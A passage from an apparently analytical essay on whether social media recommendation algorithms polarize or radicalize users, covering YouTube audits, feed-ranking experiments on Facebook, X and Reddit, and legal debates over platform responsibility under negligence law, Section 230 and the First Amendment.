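| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
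| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Just 1 percent of participants reached an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* puts YouTube's regular users in the United States at about 247 million, and 1 percent of that would be about 2.5 million people. But most of them would have watched very little. Among participants who saw any extremist video, those who didn't subscribe to an extremist channel watched an average of 0.04 minutes a week, or about two and a half seconds.

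Under the last two conditions, a subscription counts as a sign that the person already wanted such videos. That is reasonable for 2020, but an earlier recommendation may have led to the subscription. If YouTube recommended an extremist channel to a man in 2017 and he subscribed, the study counts everything he watched there in 2020 as his own demand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures a lower bound.

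Many of the participants had answered questions about race and gender in 2018 surveys. Hostility toward women strongly predicted viewing of alternative channels. With other traits held at typical values, the model predicted 0.4 minutes a week on these channels for the least hostile people and 383 minutes for the most hostile. The hostility came before the viewing that the study recorded, but it may have come after years of earlier, unrecorded viewing.

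*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a panel study by Hosseinmardi and others covering 2016 to 2019, found that people's taste for radical politics on YouTube closely matched their taste elsewhere on the web. If YouTube's recommendations had been the main reason people watched radical videos, we would expect them to watch more radical content on YouTube than they read on other sites. Recommendations could still have had some influence, since someone who discovers a movement on YouTube may go on to read its websites.

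### Comparing a feed with its user's own choices

In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) separated users' choices from YouTube's recommendations by telling some users which recommendations to click. In the fall of 2020, 1,639 American users logged into their own accounts and started from an assigned video. Some then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a rule, such as always clicking the second one.

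Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants, but only when they could choose. Under the fixed rules the difference disappeared, even though YouTube still had each person's real history. Brown and colleagues conclude that the bubble was mild and that users' clicks were its main cause. But the task began from a video, so it left out the homepage, where the sock puppets had received the most one-sided recommendations.

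The video a person was watching strongly predicted the politics of the next suggestions, and only the last video or two had much influence. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole" and distinguish it from a "radicalization pathway", in which the suggestions also become more extreme. They found rabbit holes but, on average, no sign of radicalization pathways. As people kept clicking, the range of suggestions narrowed and drifted toward moderately conservative videos for both Democrats and Republicans. Brown told The Markup that the end point was about as conservative as the Wall Street Journal.

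*Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, the team's Brookings article on an earlier version of the study, gives two possible explanations for the drift. The system may favor conservative videos, or YouTube's political videos may lean conservative overall, in which case a fair sample of them would too. Haroon and colleagues also found a rightward tilt and attributed it to bias in the algorithm, but their evidence doesn't rule out the second explanation either.

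The earlier version covered 527 people, and 14 of them, about 3 percent, ended up with suggestions that were both narrow and extreme. "Extreme" meant further left or right than 95 percent of everything YouTube had recommended in the study. Some videos will always meet a relative definition like this, so the 3 percent does not measure how many people reached anything dangerous.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) objected that most audits lack a comparison with what the same user would have watched anyway. Two of the researchers, Ribeiro and West, had also worked on the 2019 study of commenters. The team took the viewing records of 125 people from a large panel, most of them heavy consumers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history,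 so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people had chosen. The gap was widest for the people with the most extreme tastes. In a regression that controlled for each person's history, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage and 0.029 for the top sidebar video, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap didn't grow or shrink as the bots kept clicking.

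Some of this moderation was almost inevitable, because a system that mixes a person's own taste with what is generally popular will offer someone at the far end of the scale milder videos than that person picks. The 32 people with centrist tastes are the better test of the rabbit-hole claim. The bots that copied them and then followed recommendations stayed close to the center, so the system wasn't drawing moderate viewers toward the fringe.

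In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's videos. After 30 to 40 videos, the sidebar showed almost no far-right suggestions. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they lasted longer for bots with a longer far-right history. Someone who loses interest in a movement can therefore mostly clear it from the feed within days or weeks, but only by watching other videos while some of the old suggestions are still on the homepage.

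The design has two weaknesses for studying influence. People had found some of the videos in the "real" histories through YouTube's suggestions, so the experiment compares following recommendations blindly with following them selectively. It can't show what people would watch on a YouTube that recommended nothing. A bot also stays the same whatever it watches, so the experiment can't capture the changes in users that worry Russell. At one stage of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender hardened partisans' views by showing them the other side, which bots would have recorded as moderation.

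### Why the results conflict

Haroon and colleagues found a filter bubble on YouTube's homepage, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube has a moderating influence on its users. These findings may both be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that far-right videos make up 30 percent of what a man chooses to watch, 10 percent of what YouTube recommends to him, and 1 percent of what it recommends to a newcomer. The far-right share of his recommendations is ten times the newcomer's but only a third of the share in his own choices. An auditor could therefore find that YouTube personalizes politics and also that it doesn't push him further right.

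Small design decisions also affect an audit's outcome. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) varied these decisions one by one. They gave sock puppets a history of 32 videos, either mainstream or fringe (about a flat earth, for example), and started each trail of recommendations from either a popular video or an obscure one. They then compared the average view counts of the recommended videos, allowing for normal variation between identical puppets. Changing all 32 videos in the history shifted the average by 0.8 to 1.8 million views, while changing only the starting video shifted it by 1.5 to 2.9 million. Two auditors who gave their puppets the same history but started from different videos could therefore disagree about whether YouTube favors fringe videos.

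An audit's results also depend on how many recommendations it follows in a row. At the first step, the mix of recommended channels was about as varied as 24 equally common ones. By the tenth, it was about as varied as nine, and the average video had fewer than half as many views. An audit that stops after one click will miss most of this narrowing, though perhaps few people follow ten recommendations in a row.

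Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between accounts logged into YouTube and browsers that YouTube recognized only by cookies, the small files that identify a returning visitor. But they had only four sets of recommendations per condition, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their finding would support the method of Haroon and colleagues, who used cookies because 100,000 accounts would have needed phone verification. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, however, noticed in their own tests that accounts and cookie-only browsers behaved differently, and used real accounts.

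Timing may matter more than any of this. All the recommendations in the main audits here date from 2019 or later, after YouTube had announced that it would recommend borderline videos less often, whereas Tufekci was writing about the earlier system. Chen and colleagues cite simulations run during and after 2019 in which recommendations of problematic videos became less common, so the early critics and the later auditors may both have been right about the system they saw. Outsiders cannot check this, because they would have to recreate YouTube as it was, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out. The comments that Ribeiro and colleagues gathered and the panel from 2016 to 2019 cover the earlier period, but neither includes the recommendations people saw at the time.

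### Other platforms

Findings about YouTube's sidebar don't necessarily apply to other platforms. A YouTube viewer can search, subscribe or choose among about 20 suggestions. On TikTok, or in Instagram's short videos, the next item appears when the user swipes. Users therefore have fewer chances to choose what they watch, and auditors have fewer clicks to help them distinguish users' choices from the system's recommendations.

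The evidence from X hardly suggests a filter bubble. Epstein and colleagues found a slight mismatch between the posts people see and their values, whereas a bubble would surround them with posts that suit those values. If the mismatch arises because people reply to their opponents, X's feed would score well on measures of diversity even where users would rather see less of the other side.

### What this means for the three positions

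These audits give some support to the argument that technology is a neutral tool. Operators often say that a feed only gives people what they have shown they want, and researchers found this roughly true of politics on YouTube since 2019. Most people who watched extremist channels had subscribed to them, and many arrived from other sites. Forbidding YouTube to recommend such channels to people who didn't already subscribe would have prevented only a small part of the viewing in 2020.

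But the audits tested a system that YouTube's staff had already changed to recommend such videos less. If that change explains the mild results, those results are evidence of how much designers' choices affect recommendations, and YouTube before 2019 might have failed the same tests. Treating the last video someone watched as the best guide to what they want next is also a design decision, and it leads to the content rabbit holes, whether the subject is jazz or vaccines.

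Audits take the existing stock of videos as given, so they miss how platforms' incentives affect what creators make. Critics who say designers build values into technology can also point to these incentives. YouTube hosts the extremist channels and shares advertising revenue with some of them, and Chen and colleagues think this matters more than its recommendations. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) likewise treats extremism as a product of both what viewers seek and what platforms give creators a reason to make.

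The results count most against Russell's version of the third position. If YouTube had learned to make people extreme, it should have recommended more and more extreme videos to bots and volunteers who kept clicking. On average it didn't, or the shift was tiny. Russell could reply that the process takes months, or that it works through the user's changing tastes, which no bot has. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that there is little direct evidence for radicalization on YouTube, the best-known example of the process.

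YouTube's system could be steering viewers strongly toward something even if its average effect on politics is small. If football and music hold most people longest, a system built to keep them watching will recommend football and music, and an audit that scores political slant won't detect this. A small average can also include large effects on a few people. Suppose a feed leaves 995 people in 1,000 as they were and moves the other five by a full point on Haroon and colleagues' scale. The average shift is a negligible 0.005, but those five could account for most of the extremist viewing, as the heaviest 0.6 percent did in the panel.

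These audits would also miss the man whose feed suggests posts about illness. The suggestions have no political slant, and he clicks on them willingly. Bots that copied his history would probably be shown a little less about illness than he had been watching.

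## What experiments on real users found

To find out whether ranking changes people's opinions, researchers have to study real users, because bots have no opinions. They randomly assign users to different feeds and then ask all of them the same questions. This works like an A/B test, except that researchers measure what people think as well as what they click.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

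Meta let academics run several experiments on its users during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Meta's platforms and saw more political posts and more untrustworthy posts. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends.

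The two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party, often measured against feelings toward one's own. Other experiments in the collaboration removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources, also with no detectable change in attitudes, as Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* recounts. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which covered about 63,000 users, found that removing political advertisements for six weeks made no detectable difference either. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* reports that Meta has cited this research as proof that its platforms affect politics less than many people assume.

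In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Meta had altered the ranked feed during the experiment. The company made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, because it feared false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, and according to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, neither did the collaboration's other original papers. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day.

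The objection matters most for the finding about untrustworthy posts. Guess and colleagues reported that these posts made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If we set the chronological feed's share at 100, the ranked feed's was 59. Without the emergency changes, the ranked feed's share might have been about 68 if the changes took effect on election day, or 78 if they lowered the share by 24 percent throughout. These estimates are rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the public doesn't know when Meta made most of the changes. But on either assumption, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed.

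The finding about attitudes holds up better. The emergency changes probably widened the gap in misinformation between the two feeds, yet people's attitudes still did not diverge. But the changes also targeted inflammatory posts, so the experiment may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually calm ranked one. The chronological feed was also worse in some ways and better in others, and their effects on attitudes could have canceled out.

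### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiment switched users only from a ranked feed to a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change. In 2023, people on X could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the team could run the experiment without the company's help.

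The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and recorded which feed each person already used. Of those recruited, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers then assigned everyone at random to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Some people had to switch ranking on and others had to switch it off, while the rest kept the feed they had and served as comparison groups. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

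The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
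| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
| All the political opinions combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 33 percent of those who stayed there had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed. The difference is 7.4 percentage points (interval 1.8 to 13.0). Among those who switched, the share who found the investigations of Trump unacceptable was also 5.5 points higher (0.8 to 10.2), and support for Republican policy priorities was 4.7 points higher (0.7 to 8.7).

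These shifts seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The ranked feed didn't change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. On a measure combining the two, turning ranking on had an effect of −0.004 standard deviations, and turning it off had an effect of 0.002.

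Switching ranking off did not move opinions back. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because this half of the experiment had 3,759 people, about three times as many as the half that switched ranking on. The confidence interval for all the opinions combined, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.03 to +0.06. If switching ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the change would have been about −0.12, well outside that range.

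### The accounts people went on following

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's employer, calls this asymmetry "very surprising at first". To explain it, the team had several hundred participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 20 percent more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3 percent more likely. Posts from political activists were 27 percent more likely to appear, and posts from news organizations were 58 percent less likely.

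The researchers checked which accounts were followed by the 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. Those who had switched ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Those who had switched ranking off showed no significant change.

A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, including accounts they found through the ranked feed. If the ranked feed introduces a woman to an activist and she follows him, his posts will still appear if she later goes back to the chronological feed. The saved posts are consistent with this explanation. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched ranking on than for people who had never switched.

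This limits what we can conclude from the Meta experiment, because most of its participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years and had already found many of their pages and groups that way. The experiment could show the effect of removing ranking, but not what would have happened if they had never had it. Gauthier and colleagues point out that earlier experiments in which people quit Facebook did find political effects, which makes sense if quitting also stops people from seeing the accounts that ranking helped them find.

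The explanation accounts for only part of the Meta result, though. Switching X's ranking on or off didn't change affective polarization, so there is no asymmetry to explain for that measure. The findings from X also may not apply to Facebook, where people mostly connect with those they know. Nobody has yet tested this by switching Facebook's ranking on for people who were used to a feed without it.

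Even on X, the people who switched ranking on differed from those who switched it off, because each group had originally chosen its own feed. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for these traits left the results much the same, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the surveys didn't measure. The researchers also didn't randomize which accounts people followed, only which feed they saw, so they can't be sure that the newly followed accounts caused the change in opinion. A more direct test would switch ranking on for everyone, switch it off again, and then remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the users.

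### Moving hostile posts up and down

A more selective change to a feed might affect affective polarization even if switching the whole feed does not. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X that the journal *Science* published in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

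The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension did not change feeds for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one randomly assigned group and added extra ones for another, each with its own comparison group. The first group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, and the second saw 23 percent more. Afterwards, 1,256 people rated how warmly they felt toward supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

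Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party (0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with three years or more of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects may be much smaller. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

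Changing the feed in opposite directions had opposite effects, unlike in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that the extension pushed hostile posts down even when they came from accounts the person followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves those posts in. Most participants (74 percent) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

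### Six months on three platforms

It was unclear whether such an effect would last beyond a week or so. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a trial that changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One favored posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. Two replaced some political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that supporters of both parties would probably value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

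Across all five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on the team's index. The effects were clearest for the ranking that added news and the one that also pushed down outrage. However, people knew no more about the news, were no less supportive of partisan violence, and rated their experience on the platforms slightly worse.

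A drop this small could be a false alarm. The team had planned to test ten outcomes, and even if none had really changed, there would be about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the usual threshold, assuming the outcomes are independent. But the result is in the same direction as Piccardi's, and changing a feed completely could have a larger effect, since participants continued to see the ordinary feeds on their phones. An effect this small would also be easy to miss, so there may have been one in 2020 even though no change was detected.

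### An imitation of YouTube

Feeds of short posts may not work like video recommendations, and YouTube doesn't let outsiders change what it recommends. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, by Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025), therefore used a copy of the site with real videos and recommendations taken from YouTube. In three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered a random half of the participants two videos from each side. To imitate a filter bubble, it offered the others three from the same side as the last video and one from the opposing side.

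The tilted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on what they believed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. Most effects were not significant. The exceptions, both in one experiment on the minimum wage, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

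The difference in viewing was small, though. The tilted recommendations raised the share of videos that people chose from their own side by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is a quarter to half of one extra video. We wouldn't expect such a small difference to change many minds, and sessions averaged only 23 minutes.

A fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by assigning people videos instead of letting them choose. Some watched a series that became steadily more extreme and others a series that stayed at the same level, and their opinions ended up much the same. Moderates did respond to whether the series was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people, but making them steadily more extreme had no detectable additional effect. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing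 or on a small group of susceptible people. Their results are evidence against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalizes most of its users, but we can infer much less from them about a feed that someone opens every day for years.

### A deliberate tilt or a by-product

The best evidence that an operator's ordinary ranking changes opinions therefore comes from X, where the change favored conservatives. Someone at the company may have wanted that, or conservative posts may have drawn more of the reactions that the formula rewards. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it measured only the feed's effect.

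*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), published by Science Media Centre Spain, collects comments from outside experts. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi leans toward the by-product explanation. He says the algorithm promotes political posts that draw a lot of engagement, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, notes that owners' preferences may lead different platforms to influence their users differently.

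Some details in the saved posts support Quattrociocchi. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The ranking increased the presence of liberal activists by about a quarter and conservative activists by about a third, while it cut the presence of news outlets on both sides by more than half. But liberal outlets had supplied far more of the posts to begin with, so an equal percentage cut would have removed more liberal than conservative news. A rule that treats both parties alike can therefore produce part of the tilt, though someone may still have chosen to demote news.

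The timing is also evidence against the simplest account of a deliberate tilt, that Elon Musk bought the platform and ordered one. Twitter's own study found that ranking already favored the political right in most of the countries it examined in 2020, two years before Musk took over. Gauthier's experiment also took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. But we can't tell whether the tilt grew under Musk, because Twitter measured how far politicians' posts spread, while Gauthier and colleagues measured the makeup of people's feeds. Even if the tilt began by accident, Musk could have decided to keep it.

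Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different things.

| What to examine | If the tilt is a by-product | If the tilt is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative posts with equal predicted engagement | They rank equally | Conservative posts rank higher |
| Countries or periods in which left-wing posts draw more engagement | The feed tilts left | The feed still tilts right |
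| The weeks around a change of owner or an endorsement | The tilt changes only if users' behavior does | The tilt changes although users behave as before |
| A less tilted ranking that keeps users just as active | The operator has no reason to reject it | The operator rejects it |

Comparing posts with equal predicted engagement is the most direct test, but it requires the predictions that X calculates for each post. Outsiders can see only the likes and replies a post got, which depend partly on how widely X showed it. Even if the results for the two parties matched perfectly, someone could have chosen the weight on replies knowing which party it would help. Only X's internal records could rule that out.

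Comparing countries is easier for outsiders. In Twitter's study, Germany was the exception to the rightward pattern, which is some evidence against a single worldwide bias built into the code. But one exception is weak evidence, and nobody has shown that left-wing posts drew more engagement in Germany.

The trial by Stray and colleagues offers some evidence on whether X would lose anything by using a less tilted ranking. Averaged over the five alternative rankings, people spent about 19 seconds (0.32 minutes) more per day on X, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. X's own ranking apparently didn't keep desktop users there the longest, which weakens any claim that every feature of the feed is necessary to hold people's attention. But replies, advertising or time spent on phones may matter more to X, and the trial wasn't designed to remove a conservative tilt.

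Russell's theory requires the system to have learned to change people's politics to get more clicks, but neither of these explanations does. People who switched ranking on became both more active and more conservative, but the feed could have caused each change separately.

Meta's emergency changes are more direct evidence of choice than any of the opinion surveys. The company later withdrew the changes, and Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said it did so for the sake of growth.

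## Who is answerable for an effect nobody chose

Meta's managers chose to withdraw the company's emergency changes for the sake of growth, so somebody can answer for that decision. It is harder to say who is answerable for the arguments the retrained model starts in its first month, when nobody at the company yet knows why visits have risen. Philosophers have debated such cases for about two decades, and American courts now have to decide some of them.

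### The responsibility gap

In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it. Control requires knowing roughly what the machine will do and being able to make it do something else. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control and passes it to the operator along with the manual. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behavior.

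One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns from the traffic in its building. If it leaves someone waiting for half an hour, no programmer wrote the rule that caused the delay. Nobody is responsible for the delay if only people can be responsible and no person had control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

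The retrained feed seems to fit his description, since staff can't say which posts next month's version will favor. But negligence law doesn't require that much foresight. A driver can be negligent without intending to hit anyone or knowing whom the car will hit, as long as a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken more care.

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

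B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an operator could spend $200,000 asking users how they feel after a month with a new model, and one new model in fifty does $50 million of harm that the survey would catch (invented figures). The expected loss is $1 million per model, five times the cost of the survey. Skipping it would be negligent, even though nobody could say which model would do the harm. An operator that retrains fifty times a year has about a 64 percent chance of adopting at least one harmful model.

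Negligence therefore covers many cases that Matthias's argument seems to excuse, but not all. If no reasonable survey would have revealed what the feed was doing to the man with the illness posts, the operator wasn't careless. A legislature could still make the operator pay under strict liability, which applies regardless of care and has traditionally covered people who keep wild animals. The operator would then owe compensation even if nobody deserved blame. In "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci similarly separate blame from the duty to explain what happened and the duty to prevent harm. An operator might deserve no blame for the first month and still owe its users an explanation.

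Matthias's argument also weakens with time, because once staff know about an effect and could remove it, keeping it is a choice. Once Facebook's managers had read their own researchers' findings about outrage, they could no longer argue that the system was unpredictable. Twitter could still argue this in 2021, because its researchers couldn't explain the political tilt they had found.

If discovering a harm makes a company answerable for it, the company has a reason not to look. Courts partly deal with this by asking what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew, so failing to look can itself be negligent. But a plaintiff still has to prove what the company should have known, and that would be harder without internal research, such as user surveys, to use as evidence.

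### Section 230 and neutral tools

Many American suits over feeds have ended before a court reached these questions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post, as Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) explains. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. The platform loses this protection for material it helped create or develop.

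Courts have often asked whether a platform helped develop illegal content or only supplied "neutral tools". In 2008, a federal appeals court considered Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them with housing. The court held that the site had helped develop any illegal preferences that resulted. It treated the open comments box as neutral because users could write whatever they liked there.

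The federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to recommendations in Force v. Facebook (2019). Victims of Hamas attacks, along with victims' families, argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought the group's posts to people likely to support it. The court ruled against them two to one. The majority held that matching posts to readers is part of publishing, and that Facebook's algorithms were neutral because they matched all kinds of content in the same way. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed about the recommendations because he thought that by suggesting friends and groups, Facebook was sending its own message and building networks between people.

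In Twitter v. Taamneh, a related case from 2023, the US Supreme Court also described recommendation algorithms as "agnostic" about the content they match with users. It ruled for the platforms because they hadn't knowingly given substantial help to an attack, and it didn't address Section 230.

The court's idea of neutrality is narrower than Pitt's. A tool can be neutral in the court's sense if it applies one rule to everything, even if the rule contains its makers' values. X's weighted sum meets this test even when its reply weight ranks the football jab above the dog. The people who chose the weight may be able to foresee that result.

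Two appeals courts later reached opposite results. Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect, and let the case continue. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), a pastor's daughter argued that Facebook had radicalized the white supremacist who murdered her father in a Charleston church in 2015. The court in Richmond dismissed her claim. It reasoned that ranking is still publishing, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on the front page, and found too little in the complaint to connect Facebook with the murders.

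Plaintiffs can avoid the dispute by suing over a company's own design or conduct instead of posts. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Section 230 didn't protect Snap, because the claim concerned a feature the company had designed. New Mexico took the same approach against Meta. The state's Department of Justice says it deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher and based its complaint on the company's conduct and design.

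### Whose judgment a feed expresses

Platforms also have a defense under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated compiling and curating other people's posts as protected expression, at least when a platform applies its own standards for what to exclude.

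In a footnote to the decision, the Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the constitutional position "might be different" for an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

Several states have used this opening against TikTok. *TikTok After Moody*, by the law student Alexander Zhao, lists at least ten attorneys general who have defeated its motions to dismiss their cases. A North Carolina judge thought a reasonable person would see the feed as reflecting the user's choices rather than the creative expression of ByteDance, which owned TikTok. A New York judge also attributed the editorial choices at issue to the user. Other judges avoided the question by treating endless scrolling as harmful whatever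 the videos contain, or by pointing out that the First Amendment doesn't protect knowingly false claims made to customers.

Zhao proposes a test based on the information a recommender takes in and the objective it optimizes, both of which engineers control. According to the Illinois complaint, TikTok's system optimizes for engagement and uses only records of how people interact with videos. Zhao concludes that such a system can't pass on its makers' opinions about videos, because it has no information about what is in them.

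The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin thinks people exercise their judgment when they set an algorithm's objective. Algorithms maximize engagement, he writes, "because human beings programmed them to do so". Zhao answers that this reasoning is too broad. If showing people relevant posts counts as a message, a feed that only shows the newest posts first could count too, as long as its maker said it was meant to be relevant.

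Balkin is surely right that people chose engagement, but where there is a means gap, they didn't choose the posts that engagement favors. The less anyone at the company judged those posts, the weaker its claim that the feed is speech, and the easier it becomes for a state to regulate the feed. A company that relies on the First Amendment therefore weakens its own case if it responds to blame by saying that nobody chose the effect.

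The New York judge, who described the choices as the user's, isn't quite right either. The man who wants a calm feed but answers insults at eleven at night did not choose the resulting feed the way an editor chooses what to publish, even though his clicks shaped it.

Few real feeds may fit the description in the Court's footnote. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, law professors whom Zhao cites, think the number is "probably close to nil". X's boost for little-known authors and its filter for gore depend on the post or its author, as did Facebook's extra weight for live video. It is uncertain whether TikTok's feed fits, because the Philadelphia court in Anderson understood its algorithm to use the user's age and other information as well as behavior. None of the state judges has established how TikTok's recommender works, because they ruled at an early stage, when a court assumes that the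 facts in the complaint are true.

### Neutral under one law, editorial under the other

Taken together, the two defenses give a company reasons to describe the same ranking in different ways.

| The company's description | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral tool that gives users what they respond to | Helps, as in Force v. Facebook | Hurts, because the feed may express nobody's judgment |
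| The company's own editorial choice | Hurts under Anderson v. TikTok, but not under M.P. v. Meta | Helps, as in Moody v. NetChoice |

In 2025, a New York appeals court accepted both defenses in Patterson v. Meta, a group of lawsuits over a mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority held that recommending posts is publishing, which Section 230 protects, and also editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects. Goldman reports in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the vote was three to two.

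A company can argue without contradiction that its ranking is its own expression and that Section 230 protects it from liability for the posts, because other people wrote them. Similarly, a newspaper editor who puts a reader's letter on the front page expresses a judgment about the letter without having written it. The court in M.P. reasoned along these lines. A company contradicts itself only if it wins under Section 230 because its tool is neutral, as Facebook did in Force, and then tells another court that the same tool expresses its opinions.

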